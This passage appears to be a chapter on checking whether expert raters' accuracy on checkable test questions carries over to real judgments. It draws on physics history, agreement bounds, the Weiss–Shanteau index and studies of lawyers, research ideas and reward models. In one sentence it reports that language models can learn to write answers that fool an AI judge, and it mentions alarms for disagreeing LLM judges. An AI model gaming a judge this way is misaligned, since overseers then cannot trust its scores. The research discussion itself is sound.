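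It is hard to say how much the calibration contributed to the physicists' verdict, because Weber's work had other problems. A programming error had produced false coincidences between his two detectors, and he had once reported coincidences between sets of data recorded four hours apart. Collins says he never claimed that the critics were irrational. In their 2016 joint chapter about the case, Franklin and Collins still disagree about historical method and some of the physicists' intentions, but no longer about deep principles.

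The calibration was persuasive partly because physicists understood how the detector worked. A gravitational wave could affect it only by making the bar vibrate, and the rest of the apparatus responded to a vibration in the same way whatever its cause. The pulses therefore tested everything except the first step, from wave to vibration, which general relativity described. Using several different kinds of calibration also helped. An electrostatic pulse and a rotating dumbbell act on the bar through different forces, so a mistake about one need not affect the other. Finally, the critics reached the same conclusion when they changed the pulses and the analysis to allow for what Weber said was happening.

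### Calibrating a rater

No theory explains a biologist's judgment of a plan as precisely as relativity explains how a gravitational wave moves a bar, but some steps in that judgment are clear. A biologist who can't spot a missing control in a test question won't spot one in a plan either. The company could ask its biologists why they chose one plan over another. The 50 questions test part of what they do if they often mention controls and failed replications, but little of it if they mostly discuss the research team and the likely market.

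Even when a skill is well understood, a biologist can recognise a test question and answer it more carefully than usual. Weber's critics didn't have this problem, because an aluminium bar can't detect that a pulse is a test. The company therefore needs evidence about effort as well as skill, such as a comparison of how long people spend on gold questions and on ordinary ones.

The company can also use several unlike kinds of test item, each of which differs from the real work in its own way:

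| Test item | Can a rater answer from memory? | How does a rater answer? | Does it look like a test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A question about a settled fact | Yes | By recalling or solving | Yes |
| A plan with a deliberate fault | No | By finding the fault | Only if the fault is glaring |
| Two old plans with known results | Only if she knows the results | By weighing the plans | Only if she recognises them |
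| An experiment that reports next month | No | By weighing the evidence | Yes |

If the same biologists do best on all four, neither good memory nor skill at spotting planted faults can fully explain their results. This inference requires items that test different skills. Barthet and colleagues gave their annotators brightness and pitch tests, which involved different senses, but both measured how well people followed a signal with a mouse wheel.

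Different kinds of test questions can still share a weakness, as the gravitational calibrations did. The old plans and next month's experiment both come from work that somebody thought worth funding, so a biologist could do well on both and still judge poorly the unconventional plans that committees usually reject.

The company should then check whether the results change as the items come closer to the real choice. Suppose scores on the 50 questions correlate at 0.6 with scores on the faulty plans, 0.4 with forecasts of next month's experiments and 0.1 with choices between old plans. The high scorers' advantage would have nearly disappeared on the items most like the real choice, so there would be little reason to expect much of it on the company's two plans. If the correlation stays near 0.6 for all three, it is reasonable to expect a similar one on the two plans.

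Noise can make a constant correlation appear to decline from one kind of item to the next. Whether someone predicts an experiment correctly depends partly on luck, so a few forecasts measure skill less reliably than 50 factual questions do. Suppose the true correlation is 0.8 for every kind of item, and the 50 questions have a reliability of 0.8. Their observed correlation is then 0.64 with an equally reliable test, but only 0.39 with a set of forecasts with a reliability of 0.3. The company has to allow for this before it concludes that the skill doesn't carry over.

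A steady relation can also mislead, because people who take more care will do better on every kind of item. The irrelevant seed questions that worked as well as relevant ones may have measured this general carefulness. To find out whether the high scorers also have better judgment, the company could compare biologists who spent about the same time on the items and passed every attention check.

Even when the test questions closely resemble the real choice, a critic can object that the real choice is different. The company can ask the critic how. If the critic says that high-scoring biologists will overrate conventional plans, the company can look for old pairs in which an unconventional plan did better and see whether those biologists choose it, much as Drever tested Weber's idea about stored energy.

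## Experiments that could test the transfer

The company will eventually have to run an experiment to find out whether test scores carry over to its real choices. But it can learn something first by counting how often its raters agree in the records it already has.

### What agreement can rule out

Suppose two biologists judge the same 100 pairs of research plans, one plan in each pair is better, and they make the same choice in 70 pairs. In each of the other 30, exactly one of them is right, which gives them 30 correct answers between them. In each of the 70, they are either both right or both wrong, so those pairs add at most 140. Together they have at most 170 correct answers out of 200, or 85%. In general, if two raters agree at rate a,

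mean accuracy ≤ ((1 − a) + 2a) / 2 = (1 + a) / 2

The limit applies to the two biologists' average, so one could be right about all 100 pairs if the other is right about 70. It also holds when there are more than two options, because two different answers can't both be right.

In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 16 experts compare long AI-written research reports. They kept only the two best reports for each question to make the comparisons hard. Three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs, and two experts who judged the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time. If one report in each pair really is better, the experts' mean accuracy is at most about 86%.

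The paper gives agreement by topic as a kappa, a statistic that is 0 when people agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. If both options are equally common, chance agreement is 50%, and a kappa of κ means that people agree (1 + κ)/2 of the time. The last two columns here follow from that:

| Topic | Kappa | Agreement | Highest possible mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
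| Law and regulation | 0.503 | 75% | 88% |
| Science and technology | 0.476 | 74% | 87% |
| Daily life | 0.371 | 69% | 84% |
| Arts | 0.348 | 67% | 84% |

One would expect this order if reports on law differ more in their facts and reports on art differ more in taste, though the range is narrow. The limit assumes one right answer, so it doesn't apply if two experts want different things from a report on painting.

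Lv and colleagues also treat 71.4% as a practical ceiling for any model trained on these labels. That may be too low, because they score models against the majority of three experts, and a majority can be more accurate than its members. If each expert has about an 83% chance of being right on every pair, and they err independently, two of them agree about 71% of the time but the majority is right 92% of the time, so a model that always chose the better report would match 92% of the majority labels. If instead all the experts know the answer on 43% of the pairs and guess at random on the rest, two of them still agree about 71% of the time, but no model could match more than about 71% of the labels on average. All three experts agree on about 57% of pairs in both cases, so agreement rates can't show which case is closer to the truth.

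Comparing experts' answers can therefore refute a claim that they are accurate but can't establish one. Two biologists who agree about every pair may be right every time or wrong every time. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses this asymmetry to build alarms for language models that judge other models' answers. An alarm goes off when the judges' answers differ so much that at least one judge must have fallen below a chosen accuracy, whatever the right answers are. Mistakes that the judges share don't set it off.

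The company could use the same reasoning to detect when accuracy fails to transfer. If two raters average 90% on gold questions and do just as well on the real comparisons, they must agree on at least 80% of those comparisons. If they agree on only 65%, their mean accuracy there is at most 82.5%, so some of their accuracy has not transferred. But the company can't infer ρ from this, because everyone may do worse on harder work while the best raters on the gold questions are still the best on the real comparisons.

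An experiment could also test whether experts who score high on checkable questions agree with each other on uncheckable ones more than low scorers do. If errors are independent, two raters who are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions would agree on 68% of them, and two who are each right on 60% would agree on 52%. More agreement among the high scorers would be some evidence that accuracy transfers, but they might also agree because they learned the same rules of thumb from the same textbooks.

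### The Weiss–Shanteau index

Even one rater's scores contain some evidence, if she scores the same things more than once. Weiss and Shanteau argued in *Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003) that an expert must be able to tell different cases apart and must treat similar cases alike. Their index combines the two:

index = discrimination / inconsistency

One way to calculate discrimination is to take the variance of the items' average scores and multiply it by the number of times the rater scored each item. Inconsistency is then the variance among her scores for the same item, averaged over all the items. Here are three raters who each scored three essays twice, on a scale from 0 to 100:

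| Rater | Essay A | Essay B | Essay C | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 38, 42 | 58, 62 | 78, 82 | 100 |
| Ben | 30, 50 | 50, 70 | 70, 90 | 4 |
| Clara | 78, 82 | 58, 62 | 38, 42 | 100 |

Anna and Ben give the essays the same average scores, but Ben's scores for the same essay vary much more, so his index is far lower. Unlike in a simple test of consistency, a judge who scores everything the same gets no credit on the index.

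But Clara ranks the essays in the opposite order to Anna and has the same index. If essay C is the best, Clara is consistently wrong. Weiss and Shanteau describe discrimination and consistency as necessary for expertise, and a rater who lacks either is probably not judging expertly. But a rater can have a high index while making the same mistake every time, such as always preferring the shorter essay.

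The evidence that the index identifies experts is mixed. In the original article, the index distinguished experts from non-experts in two studies. In *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the risk in various weather scenarios. The three groups' scores on the index did not differ significantly, and the scores were unrelated to flight experience. Perhaps flying does little to improve people's judgment of weather risks, or perhaps the index doesn't measure what pilots learn. Researchers would need another way to identify who judges the risks well to decide between these explanations.

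### Hiding answers that exist

To check whether the raters are right, the company needs answers to compare their judgments with. The cheapest option is to use questions that have already been answered, hide the answers, and ask the raters for their impressions.

For example, the company could give its biologists pairs of published experiments that other laboratories later repeated, where only one of each pair replicated. It would remove the names and dates, allow two minutes per pair, and ask which finding is more convincing. The biologists would have no time to work through the statistics and couldn't look anything up, so they would have to judge by impression, much as they might judge two plans. If those who did best on the 50 questions also did best here, their skill would have carried over from questions they could answer outright to these judgments. Holding back some of an expert panel's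 seed questions doesn't test this, because the panel answers all of them in the same way.

The result can mislead if the biologists recognise the experiments, or if the good ones quickly spot the decisive fact and never have to rely on an impression. The study would then be another knowledge test with a shorter time limit. The time limit can also hide good judgment, because a biologist who thinks slowly may do badly at two minutes a pair but be the best judge of a plan when she has an afternoon.

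The known answer may also not measure quality. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains why it would be risky to test lawyers by asking which of two briefs the winning side filed. A strong brief can lose because the facts or the judge's preferences are against it. Someone who often picks the winner may be good at guessing which side had the easier case but know little about what makes a brief good.

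Luck in the outcomes also makes raters look more alike than they are. Suppose the better of two plans gets the better result only 70% of the time. A biologist who always picks the better plan will seem right 70% of the time. One who picks it 80% of the time will seem right 62% of the time, and one who picks it 60% of the time will seem right 54% of the time. The real difference between the last two is 20 percentage points, but the outcomes show a difference of only eight.

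### Making work of known quality

Researchers can avoid this kind of luck by deliberately producing better and worse work. Yang and colleagues did this with 30 legal tasks from a collection built by Harvey, a company that makes AI systems for lawyers. The tasks included revising a clause in a client's favour and drafting questions for a first interview. The researchers prompted the language model Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers that were excellent, good or intermediate on six qualities, including precision, completeness and nuance.

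Fifty-one lawyers with a median of ten years' experience judged the answers. On some tasks they compared two answers, and on others they scored each answer against criteria written by legal experts. In the comparisons, they preferred the answer meant to be better 66.9% of the time. When they used the criteria, the answer meant to be better scored higher only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. A comparison took a median of 1.9 minutes, and scoring one answer took 4.7 minutes.

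Pooling the comparisons worked much better than relying on any one of them. For each task, Yang and colleagues combined all the lawyers' comparisons into a single ranking of the three levels. Its correlation with the intended ranking averaged 0.91, compared with 0.15 for the pooled scores from the criteria.

But the answer intended to be better was also the longer one in 99.3% of the original comparisons. Yang and colleagues therefore brought back 12 of the lawyers for another 300 comparisons. They kept the excellent answer from each pair and had the model rewrite the weaker one until it was longer. The share of these pairs in which the lawyers preferred the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

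The researchers estimated the effect of length with a simple model. Let L be the part of the preference linked to length, and Q the part linked to everything else. If being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it, then

before: 0.5 + Q + L = 0.703

after: 0.5 + Q − L = 0.437

Subtracting the second line from the first gives L = 0.133, which leaves Q = 0.070. Length was therefore linked to about 66% of the excellent answers' original advantage over chance. This estimate is rough because there were only 12 lawyers, and its 95% interval runs from about 44% to 94%.

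The lawyers may have had good reason to like longer answers, because an answer that covers more exceptions has to be longer. Rewriting the weaker answer may also have improved it. But a design like this can mislead, because a rater who knew no law and always chose the longer answer would have recovered the intended order almost perfectly. Pooling the lawyers' ratings doesn't remove a preference that most of them share.

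Lawyers with 20 or more years' experience chose the intended answer least often, 55.7% of the time, compared with 74.6% for those with up to three years. The groups had only seven and three lawyers, so the difference may be due to chance. If it isn't, the senior lawyers may judge worse, care less about length, or have a different idea of excellent work from the one in the prompt. In all three cases, an employer who treated the intended answers as correct would rank them last.

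That is a risk whenever the people who make the materials also decide what is better, as Götz did with his altered designs. Yang and colleagues had a lawyer with over 30 years' experience review their approach. The review makes the intended order more credible, but the order still rests on expert opinion.

To measure transfer this way, a law firm would also need to test each lawyer on checkable questions, such as filing deadlines and the contents of statutes, and see whether the high scorers rank the answers in the intended order more often. The firm should keep the answers equally long and vary one quality at a time, because in real work a thorough answer may be unclear, or a precise one incomplete.

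### Carrying out what was judged

The company could also carry out the plans that its biologists judged. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, did this with 43 ideas for research on language models, 19 from human experts and 24 from an AI system. Experts had already rated the written ideas. The researchers randomly assigned each idea to someone who had chosen its topic, and who then spent about 100 hours carrying it out and wrote a short paper. Then 58 expert reviewers rated the papers without knowing whether a person or an AI system had come up with each idea.

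| Average score out of 10 | On paper | After execution |
|---|---|---|
| Human ideas, overall | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| AI ideas, overall | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| Human ideas, effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| AI ideas, effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 |

On paper, the AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas. After execution they scored lower, though this difference wasn't statistically significant when each idea counted once. The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures that both sets of reviewers used. Si and colleagues also report that scores before and after execution were only weakly correlated in most cases. The AI ideas that had seemed most exciting on paper tended to seem less exciting after execution.

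This is a warning for anyone who funds research based on written plans. A company that followed the first set of ratings would have favoured the AI ideas and probably gained nothing.

But the outcomes were again ratings. The second set of reviewers had better-informed opinions because they could see the results of the experiments, but nobody checked whether those opinions were accurate. If the first reviewers' scores hardly predict the second reviewers' scores, either group may have judged badly, or both sets of scores may just be noisy, since each paper had only four or five reviews.

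The two sets of reviewers were also judging somewhat different things. Reviewers of the written ideas often assumed that an idea would work when they scored it, and one said that the score depended entirely on how the experiments turned out. Six of the AI ideas called for people to evaluate the results, but the researchers who carried them out used automatic evaluation instead to save time and money. One of these ideas had excited a reviewer because native speakers of several languages would take part, and a later reviewer complained that nobody had checked the outputs by hand. But leaving out all six ideas didn't change the main conclusions.

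Execution can also remove the worst ideas from the comparison. One participant found an idea so vague that they had to invent details of the method to make it feasible, and Si and colleagues dropped that project. If many ideas were dropped this way, the remaining ones would make the first reviewers look better than they were.

The study doesn't measure transfer either, because Si and colleagues did not compare their reviewers' ratings with scores on checkable questions. Somebody could add that comparison fairly cheaply, because the ideas have already been carried out. Paying people to do that cost roughly $114,000 for 43 ideas, at $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus for finishing, not counting computing. Any number of new raters who haven't seen the results can now judge the same ideas, which make 903 different pairs. A researcher could give each rater a knowledge test, then see whether the high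 scorers more often pick the idea that turned out better. It would help to define "better" in advance, for example as how much a method raised accuracy over an existing one, so that the answer doesn't depend on another panel's opinion.

### Selecting one panel by test and another at random

All of these experiments estimate how well individuals judge, but the company wants to know whether using the test leads to better decisions. To find out, it can select one panel of biologists by score and another at random from the same applicants, have both panels choose between the same pairs of plans, and compare how their choices turn out. This measures the gain from using the test directly, and it tests the whole argument at once, including whether the selected biologists apply their skill to the real work.

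The company needs to carry out both plans only when the panels disagree, because cases where they choose the same plan don't show which panel is better. Suppose the random panel picks the better plan 60% of the time and the selected panel 65%, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 47% of the pairs, and the selected panel will be right in 55% of those disagreements. To have an 80% chance of detecting that advantage, the company would still need about 690 disagreements, which means carrying out nearly 1,400 research plans, even assuming that the results always reveal which plan was better.

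The experiment is more practical where choices are easy to carry out. An online newspaper could have two panels of editors choose between headlines and show both headlines to readers, though it might only find out which panel is better at attracting clicks. An AI developer could train one reward model on labels from selected raters and another on labels from randomly chosen ones, then use each to train a copy of the same language model. The developer would need a third group to judge the two finished models, because the selected raters would probably favour the one trained on their own labels.

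What people know about the panels can also bias the comparison. Laboratory staff may work harder on a plan if they know that the best biologists chose it. Panel members may take more care if they know they were chosen for their high scores rather than by lottery, so the company should tell both panels the same thing about how it chose them.

A similar experiment on language models shows why later results can be worth checking. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small models to predict the scores that a larger model would give to answers. Some of the small models reasoned before scoring, and others scored immediately. After this training, the two kinds differed much less on a fixed test, but the results were very different when they were used as judges to train other models. Models trained with the reasoning judges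 earned high scores from the larger model, while those trained with the other judges eventually began to earn lower scores. Even the high scores were partly misleading, because models can learn to write answers that fool a judge.

### How many raters it takes

Estimating ρ is cheaper than comparing panels, but it still takes more people than most of the studies so far have used. Each rater answers the checkable questions and also makes target judgments that somebody can score, for instance on ideas that have already been through an experiment. The researcher then calculates the correlation between the two scores. With the usual 5% threshold for significance and an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of r, the number of raters needed is about

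n = (2.80 / z)² + 3, where z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

If both measures are perfectly reliable, detecting a correlation of 0.3 (z = 0.31) takes about 85 raters. If the checkable test has a reliability of 0.8 and the scored judgments have a reliability of 0.5, a true ρ of 0.3 will show up as a correlation of only 0.3 × √(0.8 × 0.5), or 0.19, and detecting it takes about 216 raters. For a true ρ of 0.5, the study needs about 29 raters with perfectly reliable measures and about 76 with these less reliable ones.

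Even a reliability of 0.5 would require each biologist to judge about 95 pairs, if their true accuracy averages 60% with a standard deviation of five percentage points. For 216 biologists, that makes more than 20,000 judgments. At two minutes each, as in the legal comparisons, they would take about 680 hours. At an hour each, they would take more than 20,000 hours, which hardly anybody could pay for.

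The researcher should also test people who failed the qualification test, to avoid range restriction. If the study included only people who passed, and their spread of skill were half that of all applicants, the researcher would need more than 320 raters to detect a correlation that is ρ = 0.3 among all applicants, even with perfectly reliable measures.

A small study that finds no correlation is only weak evidence that there is none. Suppose the company tested its forty biologists and found a correlation of exactly zero. The 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.31 to 0.31. Correcting for reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 would widen it to about −0.49 to 0.49, so the test could be useless, quite useful or harmful.

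### Training language models on one kind of task

Researchers can train many copies of the same language model in different ways, which they can't do with a human expert. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model trained to continue text but not yet trained as a chat assistant. They trained one copy on 5,000 mathematics problems, using a program that rewarded correct final answers. They trained another on 5,000 open-ended chat prompts, using a reward model that scored whole replies without being given correct answers. They trained a third on the mathematics problems, using the reward model to score the answers.

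They then tested every version on both kinds of task. They used MATH500, a set of mathematics problems with known answers, and AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's replies to those of a fixed competitor, with a correction for length.

| Training | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics, scored by a program | 79.8 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics, scored by a reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 |
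| Chat, scored by a reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 |

Training on checkable mathematics improved open-ended conversation less than half as much as chat training did, adding 25.6 points on AlpacaEval compared with 56.9. Chat training, however, improved mathematics nearly as much as mathematics training did, adding 7.6 points on MATH500 compared with 8.2. Yin and colleagues found the same asymmetry when they repeated the experiment on a model with about twice as many parameters.

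The third version helps to explain the asymmetry. Replacing the program with a reward model while keeping the mathematics problems added only 4.4 points on AlpacaEval, and then switching to chat prompts added another 26.9. Two correct solutions to a competition problem may not differ much in ways that matter to a reader, so scoring them with a reward model adds little. Replies to an open-ended request differ in many ways, often including whether they are correct. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may therefore already reward sound reasoning.

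Training may also have drawn out abilities that the model already had. Training on only 1,000 chat prompts, with no correct answers to learn from, raised its MATH500 score from 71.6 to 76.4. The untrained model scored only 4.3 on AlpacaEval, and almost any training that teaches a model to answer the question and then stop might raise a score that low, even if it teaches nothing about what makes a reply good.

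The open-ended results also depend on the judgment of another language model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, which picked the better replies. When Yin and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash judge the same comparison, the version trained on mathematics scored 8.9 and the version trained on chat scored 21.9. The order was the same, but both scores were about a third of what they had been. The agreement on order is reassuring, though both judges could favor qualities that human readers don't. If the reward model favors those qualities too, chat training partly taught the model to score well with these judges.

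Even if human readers confirmed every score, the experiment would not settle the question about human raters. Yin and colleagues changed a model's training and measured the effect, whereas the company has to choose among people who already differ. Teaching all forty biologists more about enzymes might improve everyone's choice of plans equally, without making the high scorers any better than the rest. Or the people who already know most about enzymes might choose best, even though extra lessons would not improve anyone's choices. This could happen if whatever made those people curious about enzymes also made them think hard about experiments.

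The models also wrote answers, whereas raters judge answers written by someone else. Correlating the scores of many different models would also be a poor way to estimate ρ. The correlation would largely reflect model size, because large models do better than small ones at most things.

A closer parallel would be to train copies of one model to pick the correct answer from pairs with known answers, then have them judge research ideas that somebody has since carried out. If the copies got better at this, it would show that training on checkable comparisons can improve that model's judgment of research ideas. The company would still have to test biologists to find out whether the same is true of them, because the training runs in Yin and colleagues' study took about three hours each, while a biologist learns from far fewer experiments over many years.
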